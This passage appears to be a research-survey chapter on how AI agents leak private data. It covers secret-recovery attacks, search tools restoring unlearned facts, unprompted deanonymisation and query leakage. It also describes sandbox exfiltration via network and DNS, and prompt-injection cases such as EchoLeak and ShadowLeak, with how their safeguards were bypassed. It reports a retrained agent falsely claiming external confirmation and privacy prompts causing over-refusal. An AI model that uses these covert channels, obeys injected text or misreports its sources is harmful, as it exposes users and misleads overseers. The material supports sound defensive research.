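A filter that deletes every reply containing a secret number could make the number easier to infer, because it guarantees that the number never appears. Debenedetti and colleagues exploited the same weakness in filters for memorised training data, where text that got through could not be on the blocked list.

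### From PINs to personal memories

Most of these experiments used numbers as both the secret and the answer. In the main tests, replies to requests for stories or recipes leaked almost nothing. But another test used 178 real user prompts with one-digit secrets. The researchers deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them, and a decoder still identified the secret 61% of the time for Opus, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the length of the reply was the best clue to the secret.

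A test on personal memories is closer to the clinic's problem. Fairoze and colleagues used a profile from CIMemories, a benchmark for how assistants use stored personal details. They gave Opus random selections of 15 memories and had it write routine messages. A decoder then predicted whether each memory had been in the context. They compared the decoder with a general language model that checked the messages for explicit repetition of each memory.

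The score, called the advantage, is the share of present memories that a method detects minus the share of absent memories that it wrongly reports. The decoder scored 0.319 and the text judge 0.058. In one email about productivity at work, both methods detected a memory about taking leave to attend court, which the email mentioned. Only the decoder detected that the user had read two books on adoption, which the email did not mention.

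An advantage of 0.319 is far from enough to learn about a person's life reliably. The decoder found 64% of the memories that were present but also reported 32% of those that were absent. When the researchers made it as cautious as the text judge, it found 14% of present memories, compared with the judge's 8%. The test covered only one user's profile, and the memory to look for had to be specified in advance. Still, whether someone has a health condition is often a yes-or-no secret, and an employer may already suspect which condition to test for.

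### When the observer has the model's weights

An observer who can download the model needs no decoder. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, a four-digit PIN and asked it for ten random even numbers. The observer knows the weights, the wording of the instructions and the format of the secret. They insert each candidate PIN into the instructions in turn and calculate how probable the observed list would have been. Each list receives a score:

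score(s) = (1/T) × Σ log P(tokenₜ | instructions containing s, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the list and s is the candidate PIN. The observer adds the scores over all the lists and chooses the PIN with the highest total. The right PIN may score only slightly higher on one list, but the small differences accumulate.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call this subliminal leakage. It differs from subliminal learning, which Anthropic describes as a model picking up a preference by training on another model's apparently unrelated output. Here, nobody trains a model on the lists. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggests that training links the probabilities of unrelated tokens, such as "owl" and "087", which might explain how a secret affects other numbers. However, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* finds that subliminal learning can occur without such links.

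To rule out simple copying, the researchers discarded any list that contained the PIN, the same digits in another order, or a number that differed from it in one digit. They recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, using about 20 of the remaining lists for each PIN. The correct PIN was among the top five candidates for 36 of the 50, so an attacker allowed five guesses would usually succeed.

The method worked less well on other models. In smaller tests, it recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B, although single lists from both still leaked some information about the PIN. When the researchers asked Qwen for numbers between 1 and 10, it produced nearly identical lists whatever the PIN was, and the leakage disappeared.

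Secrecy instructions reduced the leakage here. The test had five cases, four with different PINs and one with no PIN, so chance was 20%. Under the ordinary instruction, guesses based on a single list were right 79.2% of the time. This fell to 50.4% when the model was told to act as if no password existed, and to 44.0% when it was warned of a leakage audit. These instructions told the model not to let the PIN influence its answers, whereas the long policy that increased leakage from Opus mainly told it not to output or encode the number. The studies also used different models and attacks, so the wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

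### Adding noise to token probabilities

A developer can try to hide the secret's influence by adding random noise to the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for the 22 tokens that Qwen uses to write numbers. The attack recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise, and none with stronger noise.

The stronger noise raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 8.3 to 10.3. Adding the same noise to every token raised it to 252. The noisy runs also used a lower-precision copy of the model, so the researchers do not conclude that the noise caused the fall in recovery. An observer might average out the noise by collecting more lists.

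*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) provably limits how much private words can affect each token of the output, even if an attacker chooses the request. The system runs the model once with the private words and once without them, then mixes the two sets of token probabilities so that the result stays within a fixed distance of those from the run without the private words.

The limit weakens with every token, and for documents of up to 900 tokens the total ε was between 16 and 66. Even an ε of 16 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about nine million. Actual attacks fell far short of that, picking the right private words from five candidates at most 29% of the time, compared with 63% without protection and 20% by chance. But simply deleting the private words gave similar protection and text of similar quality. The proof also covers only words that someone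 has marked as private, and an agent that writes long notes and many queries would use far more ε than a single document does.

### What a text filter can certify

A text filter can certify, to the accuracy its developers have measured, that a reply does not state or imply what they designed it to detect. This is useful because anyone can read a direct disclosure, while most of the attacks above take more work. The attacker needed several replies to recover a whole four-digit number, and had to know its length. When the attacker had only one reply or an untrained reader, the task was usually to choose among a few known possibilities. But some secrets are easier to guess. Holtzman and West also had Opus read its own stories and guess the secret word, with up to 20 attempts and no list of candidates, and it named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials.

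The filter cannot certify that the reply carries no information about the secret, because that depends on what the model would have written if the secret had been different. Opus told its joke about atoms both when the word was "violin" and when it was "justice", so the joke did not reveal which of the two words was the secret. If a model told that joke only when the word was "violin", the joke would reveal the secret completely, even though the filter would be checking the same harmless sentence.

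A better check compares the reply with what the model would have written without the secret. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) uses the average probability of a reply's tokens to test whether the reply depends on hidden instructions. If it seems to, the system writes a new reply using harmless substitute instructions. Blocking the first reply instead would also leak information. In the paper's example, an email assistant has a secret limit of 100 words, and an attacker asks it to repeat sentences that state different limits. If the system blocked only the replies that stated a limit close to 100, the attacker would learn roughly what the limit is.

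In tests on two small models, this reduced the success of direct attempts to extract the instructions to about the level seen with a model that had never received them. But the check applies to one reply at a time and allows a chosen rate of error, so it could pass 20 lists that each reveal a little about a PIN and together reveal all of it. Jiang and colleagues note that a model can keep the hidden instructions perfectly private only if it never receives them.

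## Can an agent look up what its model was made to withhold?

An agent can search for a fact that its model was made to unlearn, or that developers filtered out of the training data, and repeat what it finds. It can also combine several harmless facts to work out one that nobody wrote down. So removing a fact from a model doesn't guarantee that an agent won't reveal it, even though a model cannot reveal a hidden instruction that it never received.

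### How a search restores an unlearned fact

Unlearning lowers P(answer | question), the probability that a model produces a fact when it sees only the question. When an agent searches, the result is added to the model's context, and the reply then depends on P(answer | question, search result). If the result contains the answer, the model only has to find it and copy it, which it can still do because unlearning does not remove its ability to read.

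Chen and colleagues call this tool-mediated recovery. In one of their examples, an unlearned model was asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*. It answered "R. L. Stewart" on its own, but correctly answered H. P. Lovecraft when it had search tools.

In their threat model, a provider makes a model unlearn some facts and then releases it. A deployer builds an agent around the model, choosing its instructions and tools to try to get the facts back. The provider has no control over the agent, so it cannot block a website or switch off a tool. A deployer can also restore the facts without meaning to. For example, a company might add web search to a writing assistant to make it more accurate, and so restore knowledge of a book that the provider had removed for copyright reasons.

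The researchers' main test, RWKU, uses questions about famous people. Its recall score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the reply, with the words in the right order, so a lower score means more forgetting. A second test, MUSE, covers knowledge from the Harry Potter books. The table gives the scores for one unlearning method, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely.

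| Test and model | Original | Unlearned | Original with tools | Unlearned with tools | Unlearned and retrained, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |

On RWKU, the unlearned Qwen-3-4B with tools recalled more than the original model without them. The larger Qwen-3-8B is a clearer case, because unlearning halved its score and tools then brought it to within a point of the original model's score with tools. Recovery on MUSE was only partial.

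Running a model as an agent also changes its instructions, which could affect the score. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran the unlearned Qwen-3-4B in the same agent software with the tools switched off. It scored 45.8, so nearly all of the rise to 68.6 came from the tools. These included a database of facts about famous people and, for MUSE, a database of Harry Potter passages, so the scores come from a setting where the answers were easy to find.

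In another example, an unlearned model gave the wrong answer when asked where King was born. When run as an agent, it searched, reported that the search had not found a birthplace, and then named Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". The fact apparently came from the model's weights rather than the tool, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

### Training a model not to look

To fix this, Chen and colleagues add a second stage of training, in which the model practises as an agent with simulated tools. It attempts each question four times. A judge model gives each attempt a single score based on the tool calls, their results and the final reply, and training makes the attempts that score above the average of the four more likely. On a question about a forgotten fact, refusing scores +1, searching for the fact scores −0.5 even if the search exposes nothing, and revealing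 it in the final answer scores −2. On other questions, a correct answer scores +1 and a needless refusal scores −1, so the model cannot score well by refusing everything.

This lowered Qwen-3-4B's recall with tools from 68.6 to 47.5. With the tools switched off, the retrained model scored 45.1, so the tools no longer added much. Its recall of related facts that it was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8. It still used a tool on 63.6% of the forbidden questions, down from 76.6%. A search can reveal the question to the search company even if the reply doesn't contain the answer.

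The recall score counts any wrong answer as forgetting. When asked again about *The Lurking Fear*, the retrained agent wrongly named Ramsey Campbell as the author and said that external knowledge confirmed this. A provider may prefer this to a leak, but it gives the reader a false answer when a refusal would also have prevented the leak.

A deployer can also push the agent to search by telling it to use a tool before answering. In the researchers' test, this instruction raised recall from 47.5 to 59.6, although the model without the second stage reached 89.9 with the same instruction. The threat model excludes further training by the deployer, which anyone with the weights can attempt.

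### Models that never learned the material

Better unlearning would not solve this problem, because even a model that never saw the data can regain the knowledge from its context, as Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024). In their example, a developer removes every mention of tigers from the training data, but the model still needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. A user can then describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers.

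O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested models of this kind. They used a list of terms associated with biological threats to remove 8% to 9% of the training documents, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The gap in the models' knowledge persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject.

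Giving the models the right page was much easier. The researchers used a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models and an unfiltered one all did well with the abstract in their context. However, the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert holding the abstract would find trivial, so the result shows that filtered models can read about the subject, but not that a search gives them the expertise to plan an experiment.

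A larger gap in a model's knowledge might also make it harder for the model to understand what it reads. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes models trained on data from which medical text was removed one token at a time, with medicine standing in for dangerous subjects. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When asked a medical question, filtered models could produce medical terms but almost always misused them, so a small model like this might gain little from a medical web page.

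Rathi and Radford did not test retrieval, and they warn that more capable models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples supplied by a search tool. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because the model would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also lists online retrieval among the limits on what training can guarantee.

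O'Brien and colleagues found a partial remedy in circuit-breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models trained this way resisted answering even when given the abstract. But none of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

A provider that keeps a model's weights private can stop users from retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a provider could even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information it reads. The provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else.

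### Harmless lookups that add up

An agent can also reach a conclusion that appears in none of its sources. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. It finds a restaurant payment in the bank statement, a lunch in the calendar, a name in the contacts and a search about non-compete clauses in a log of legal queries. The assistant concludes that the user interviewed with a competitor's recruiter, and includes this in the report it sends to the user's manager. No attacker is involved, and every tool works normally.

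Qiao and colleagues call this Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk and define it by three conditions. The conclusion S must be sensitive, which they judge by categories drawn from data-protection laws and industry standards. No single tool result may be enough to infer S reliably, but all the results together must be. If I is the user's request, o₁ to o_N are the tool results and δ is the confidence that counts as reliable, the last two conditions are:

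P(S | I, oᵢ) < δ for every single result oᵢ

P(S | I, o₁, …, o_N) ≥ δ

The coin-flip example is an extreme case, because each channel revealed nothing alone and the two together revealed Anna Berg's diagnosis. The definition also covers cases where one channel reveals much more than the other. If δ is 0.9, a result that by itself raises confidence to 0.85 still counts as harmless.

The researchers built a benchmark, TOP-Bench, by choosing 300 sensitive conclusions and splitting each into harmless pieces. Six models completed 98% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 62.11% of them. Leak rates ranged from 35.33% for GPT-5.2 to 79.33% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

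That average combines two measures. In 30.95% of cases, the reply itself revealed the conclusion. In 49.33% of cases, the model answered yes when asked after the task whether the conclusion could be "fully inferred" from the evidence. The second measure is much weaker evidence. The researchers took a yes to mean that the model had already made the inference, but the question states the conclusion and the correct answer is yes in every scenario, so a model may have made the connection only when asked.

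Even the 30.95% is a problem for a filter that checks replies. The filter can look for a diagnosis or an account number, but a job interview is sensitive only because of who will read the report, so the filter would catch it only if its designers had anticipated that case.

Models can hold back if something reminds them to. In 100 of the scenarios, the researchers added cues about what each recipient should know, and the share of replies that gave the conclusion away fell from about 25% to 13%. General instructions had mixed results:

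| Instruction to the agent | Overall leakage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.11% | 98.05% |
| Check each flow against the norms of its setting | 56.28% | 91.61% |
| Review each draft from three viewpoints, including privacy, and rewrite it if any objects | 38.50% | 96.05% |
| Use only essential tools and never connect results from different tools | 25.11% | 85.50% |

The strictest instruction prevented the most leakage but also blocked legitimate work. The clinic's assistant, for example, has to connect Anna's levodopa schedule with the list of free appointments to book her blood test.

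### Identifying people from weak clues

A person's identity can also be the sensitive conclusion. Suppose Anna's employer runs an anonymous health survey of its 1,000 staff. Anna reports that she has Parkinson's disease and mentions the year she joined, her office and her choir. If these details fit one employee in 10, one in 20 and one in 25, each alone leaves at least 40 candidates. But if the details are unrelated, only one employee in 5,000 would fit all three by chance, so there is about an 82% chance that nobody else at the firm does. An agent with the staff directory and the choir's website could then name her.

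Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested how well agents do this. They began with a well-known 2008 case in which Narayanan and Shmatikov identified people in the Netflix Prize dataset, a collection of film ratings without names. Ko and colleagues took 1,000 users from the dataset and gave an agent a few of one user's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates. The agent had to find that user's full record.

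With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 algorithm all found the right record at least 97% of the time. With two ratings, GPT-5 found it in 79.2% of cases and the algorithm in 56.0% to 60.2%, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 found it in 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. The agents could run code but not search the web. Experts had designed the algorithm for this task, while the agents worked from a general description in plain language.

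Ko and colleagues also gave an agent with web access 40 search histories from AOL's 2006 release. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm. The researchers had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so this 25% rate can't be generalized to all search histories.

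An agent may identify someone without being asked to. InferLink, a benchmark from the same paper, gives the agent two tables of ten records each, with exactly one person in both. When the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the rates were 85% to 100% for Claude 4.5 and 80% to 90% for GPT-5.

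On ordinary questions, a privacy instruction reduced Claude's identification rate from 77% to 7% and its task success from 97% to 92%. When the user named a person to look for, the same instruction reduced identification from 98% to 3%, but task success fell from 99% to 45% because Claude refused too often. GPT-5's task success fell far less, from 87% to 82%.

People who post under pseudonyms face the same risk. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link their real names have probably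 been less careful than those who want to stay anonymous, so the success rate for typical pseudonymous accounts is likely lower.

### Has anything leaked if the information was public?

An agent can leak information by repeating a web page that anyone can read, because leakage depends on what the observer knows, and a public fact can be new to a particular observer. Someone still has to find the fact and realise whom it concerns. Lermen and colleagues use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that this effort used to give. How much it matters that the page was already public therefore depends on what the guarantee was for.

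If the aim is to remove a person's data from a model, the objection largely succeeds. Strict unlearning guarantees a model like one never trained on the data, and an agent can quote a newspaper without violating that guarantee. The person would have to raise the matter with the newspaper. Shumailov and colleagues exclude this use of unlearning from their criticism, and Chen and colleagues do not count every retrieval that names its source as a failure.

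However, the objection does not cover copies that were never public, such as the clinic's own notes about Anna. It also fails if the provider promised more than removal. If the provider promised that the model would never disclose a fact, a reply that names its source still breaks that promise because it contains the fact.

For hazardous knowledge, the objection holds when the danger lies in a single fact that is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a language model adds little there, since people could use the search tool themselves. The objection is weaker when the danger lies in knowing which of many papers matter, how they fit together and why an experiment failed. An agent that can work these things out gives a novice something that no single page contains. No one has measured how much of that ability filtering removes from a highly capable model with search, and the open-book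 test was too easy to show this.

The objection fails if the aim is to stop anyone from drawing a conclusion. The job interview was not in the bank statement, and Anna's Parkinson's disease is not on the choir's website. The sensitive fact becomes available only when someone connects the pieces, so the openness of each piece is no defence. Anna's employer could always have hired an investigator to identify one survey respondent, but at $4 an attempt it could try to identify all 1,000 for $4,000.

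## What leaves the system when an agent searches the web or runs code?

When an agent looks up a fact on the web, it sends the search query to another company. That company still has the query even if a filter later blocks the agent's answer.

Opening a web page sends a message too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a site receives the full address a visitor requests, and that websites commonly log these addresses. If the clinic's assistant adds a patient's medication to the end of an address, the site's operator can read it in the log.

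### What an observer can piece together from searches

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's web searches reveal about private documents. They built 1,001 research tasks, each a chain of two to seven short questions. The answer to one question supplies a detail the agent needs for a later one. Most chains move between a company's synthetic internal files and a fixed collection of web pages.

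The observer in these tests sees every web query in order and nothing else. It cannot see the company's files, the agent's searches of those files, its reasoning or its final answer. A search provider, a logging service or a browser extension could be in this position. Gurung and colleagues used a language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, as the observer and measured three levels of leakage:

- Intent leakage means that the observer can work out which questions the agent is researching.
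- Answer leakage means that the observer can answer a question about the private files when someone gives it the question.
- Full-information leakage means that the observer can state a true private fact without any such prompt.

Answer leakage slightly overstates the danger, because the observer is given the question and so knows what to look for. But some real observers, such as a suspicious employer, already have a question in mind.

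In one example, the internal files of a company called Lee's Market show that its online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. The agent first runs two web searches about the company's traffic growth that year, which reveal what it is looking for but not the answer. It then finds the figure in the company's files, which the observer cannot see. To answer the next question, it searches the web for the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%.

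The search about Instagram doesn't mention Lee's Market, but the observer sees that search arrive just after two about traffic growth and can guess that 15% is the figure the agent was looking for. The observer can then claim that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020, which is true and private.

A filter that checked each query separately would probably pass all three, since the first two name the company without the figure and the third gives the figure without the company. In the expense-report example from Qiao and colleagues, the agent combined harmless tool results into a sensitive conclusion, whereas here the observer combines the pieces that the agent sends out.

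### How often agents leak through their searches

Gurung and colleagues tested six models with public weights on 344 of the tasks. They counted a task as solved only if the agent answered every question in the chain correctly. Their main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of tasks in which at least one of the observer's answers or claims fully or partly matched a private fact. They ran each model with ordinary instructions and again with a privacy prompt that described the risk and discouraged revealing searches.

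| Model | Tasks solved | Privacy leakage | Tasks solved with privacy prompt | Privacy leakage with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 34.0% | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 50.1% | 27.2% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 51.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 9.7% | 60.8% | 1.9% |

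Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so solving more tasks does not require leaking more. The privacy prompt cut Gemma's leakage by four-fifths but made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash. When the prompt helped, it seemed to work mainly by making models search the web less. With the prompt, Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 3.2 web searches per task instead of 3.8, and solved fewer tasks.

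The prompt backfired on one small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, which the researchers tested separately. The model hardly ever searched the web without the prompt, but it searched more than three times as often with it, and the share of tasks in which it leaked rose from 0.7% to 3.0%.

These rates do not measure how often agents leak in ordinary office work. Gurung and colleagues wanted tasks likely to make an agent leak, so they kept a candidate question only if at least one of a model's trial searches included the detail linking one document to the next. Their observer also saw every query from a single task, whereas a real search company might see only some of them, mixed with other people's queries.

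However, a stronger observer can find more leakage. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced StepFun-3.5-Flash as observer and judge for 100 of the tasks, the measured leakage from Qwen3-4B-Instruct's searches rose from 38.3% to 52.0%.

### Training an agent to search more discreetly

Training an agent only to complete tasks made it leak more private information. Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. They rewarded it for searching the right source and choosing the right document, with no penalty for revealing private information. It then solved 59.3% of tasks, up from 48.7%, but its privacy leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model ran 7.4 web searches per task, which gave the observer nearly twice as many queries to work with as before.

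The researchers' alternative, Privacy-Aware Deep Research, adds that penalty. Using a large model to judge every search during training would cost too much, so they trained a small model to estimate the probability P that a set of queries leaks something private. Each time the agent sends a new batch of queries w, the software calculates two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

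Here W is the new batch together with recent earlier ones. The direct cost measures what the batch reveals by itself, and the mosaic cost measures what it adds to the earlier queries. The penalty is the larger of the two.

Suppose P is 0.4 for the two searches about Lee's Market, 0.1 for the Instagram search, and 0.9 for all three together. The Instagram search has a direct cost of zero but a mosaic cost of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent receives a penalty for a search that looks harmless. If P had already been 0.8 before the Instagram search, the penalty would be only 0.1, because most of the leak would have come from the earlier searches.

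With this training, the model solved 58.1% of tasks and its privacy leakage fell to 6.5%, compared with 15.1% with the direct cost alone. The model made more web searches per task than before training (5.1, up from 3.8), so the improvement came from the content of its queries. The share of queries that included the company's name fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

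In one task about MediConn Solutions, a fictional healthcare company, the original model searched for a fall in unauthorised access attempts at MediConn. The retrained model searched for the effect of password policies on such attempts in healthcare generally. But another of its queries named MediConn alongside security policy changes, and the observer partly recovered a private fact.

The training did much less to hide the subject of the research. With Opus 4.7 as the observer, intent leakage fell only from 96.3% to 75.7%. A company may not mind if a search provider knows that it is reading about password policies, but for the clinic the subject itself can be confidential, as in the levodopa query.

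Simple software can also remove details from a query before it leaves the system. Gurung and colleagues tested a program that deleted the company's name and any names, dates or figures that the agent had already seen in the private files. This reduced the untrained model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without affecting how many tasks it solved. Deleting every name, date and figure, whatever its source, reduced leakage to 3.8%, but the model solved only 42.5% of tasks. Combining the milder version with the privacy training reduced leakage to 2.0%, and the model solved 57.5% of tasks.

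That program would be a sensible first step for many companies, since it needs no retraining. It would help the clinic less, because it can delete Anna's name from a query but not the name of her drug, which the search needs.

The privacy training has worked on small models (up to 7 billion parameters) in one agent design. It changes how a model tends to search but does not limit how much the queries can reveal. The model that calculates the penalty also missed about a quarter of the leaking examples in its own test.

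### What running code adds

A search query is text, so software can read it before the agent sends it. A program's effects are harder to check from its text. For example, a short script that loads a file and uploads the result contains no private information, but running it may send whatever was in the file.

Developers usually run an agent's code in a sandbox, an environment that separates it from the rest of the computer. Many sandboxes use a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and memory. This can stop a program from damaging the host machine, but a program with an internet connection can still send out any data it can read. Vercel, which sells such a sandbox, makes this point in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026). A program doesn't need to escape the virtual machine to steal a file, because it can send the file out over the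 same connection it uses to download software.

The network settings therefore matter as much as the virtual machine. By default, Vercel gives a sandbox unrestricted access to the public internet. Customers can instead block all access or write an allowlist of the only destinations that programs may contact. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation describes these controls as a critical tool for preventing data theft.

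Blocking ordinary connections may still let data out through DNS. Before a program contacts a website, it usually asks a DNS server to translate the site's name into a numerical address, and the name in that request can carry data. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that the security company BeyondTrust found such a gap in an Amazon service that runs code for agents. The article warns customers not to assume that the service's sandbox mode stops all outgoing data. Vercel's strictest setting also blocks DNS requests.

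A program can also leak private information without sending any private text. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes a script that crashes on any medication it does not recognise. If levodopa is the only such medication, anyone who can see that the script failed on Anna's record learns that she takes it, even if the error message contains nothing from the record.

Files can also carry information out of the sandbox, because other programs may open them later. The assistant might save a schedule inside the sandbox, and a calendar program outside might copy it to every receptionist's phone. The sandbox's network rules do not apply to the calendar program. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a TechRadar article, describes a similar weakness in coding agents, which arises when software outside the sandbox reads what the agent has produced.

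Programs often need passwords or API keys, which are codes that give software access to a paid or private service. If a key is inside the sandbox, any program there can copy it, and a thief can keep using it after the sandbox closes. Vercel offers a way to keep keys outside the sandbox. Its firewall, which controls network connections, adds the key to a request only when it is going to the right service.

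A mistake in this kind of system can expose the keys themselves. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, another product for isolating agents, that could send a developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. The attack relied on an add-on called an agent kit. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), a malicious update could redirect the keys even though the developer had approved the kit earlier. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

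### How prompt injection joins the pieces

An agent can leak information by accident through its searches and the programs it runs. An outsider can also cause a leak deliberately, through prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the three conditions that make this possible the "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out.

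The clinic's assistant has all three abilities: it can open patient records, read web pages while looking for advice, and send a query or open another page. Each ability is useful, and none is enough by itself for this kind of theft. A hostile web page can do little harm if the assistant has no records to steal. If the assistant has the records but no way to send data out, the page may still confuse it, but the attacker receives nothing.

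Developers try to detect hostile text before a model reads it, but an instruction meant for an agent can look much like one meant for a person. An email asking an employee to gather the latest project files could be legitimate or an attack. Microsoft advises organisations to design their systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Researchers have developed information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go even if an attack on the model succeeds.

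### EchoLeak: a private answer with a public request inside

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025. An outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not have to open the email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question from the employee, it could put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would then request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker.

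Microsoft had several safeguards against this. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, Aim Labs, 2025) explains how the attack got past them.

| Safeguard | What it was meant to stop | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier for prompt injection | Hostile instructions reaching the model | An email that read like ordinary instructions to an employee |
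| A filter for links and images | Answers that point to outside websites | Some less common ways of writing a link |
| A list of approved sites for images | The employee's browser contacting an unknown server | An approved Microsoft service that would contact other servers on request |

The case also shows why checking whether a reader may see an answer is not enough. The employee was allowed to see the private data, so a filter for secrets the employee should not know would have let the answer through. The data leaked because displaying the answer sent a request to someone else's server. The relevant observer was that server's operator, who received the request but never saw the whole answer.

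Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) therefore overstates what happened when it calls this the first known use of prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system.

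*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, that let data from a user's inbox be hidden in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. EchoLeak needed no click. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that chat apps such as Telegram and Slack load a preview of a link as soon as it appears in a message. In these apps too, an agent's reply can send data to an attacker before anyone has read it.

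Microsoft's fix closed the paths Aim Labs had reported, but similar flaws have followed. In July 2025, Microsoft listed the blocking of "known data exfiltration methods" among its defences (Microsoft, 2025), which does not cover methods that are still unknown. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw that put private data into an image request, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*.

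### When the request leaves from the provider's servers

Companies often monitor their own networks for suspicious traffic, but a hosted agent may not use those networks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions caused the agent to search the inbox for private information and send it to an attacker's website. The request came from the Deep Research service, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring tools might have no record of it. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests.

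OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a system OpenAI now uses to try to detect when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. When it detects this, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for approval. Safe Url covers both the searches Deep Research runs and the pages it opens, so it addresses the route ShadowLeak used more directly than a check on the final report would.

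Part of the method is to check whether an address already exists on the public web. OpenAI has software that explores the web and records the addresses it finds, and ChatGPT can open those freely, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. The check helps because the agent could write Anna's diagnosis into an address it makes up, but not into one that was public before the conversation began.

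This makes theft harder but still possible, because the choice of page can carry information. If an injected instruction tells the clinic's assistant to open one public page for patients with Parkinson's disease and another for everyone else, both addresses pass the check, and whoever runs the sites learns whether the patient has the disease. With 1,024 pages to choose from, each visit could carry 10 bits. Embrace The Red also concludes that the problem is unsolved. Anthropic has had a related problem with Claude's tool for opening web pages. Willison praised the tool's protections against data theft but reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in them.

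### The Vercel flaw and the limits of an approved list

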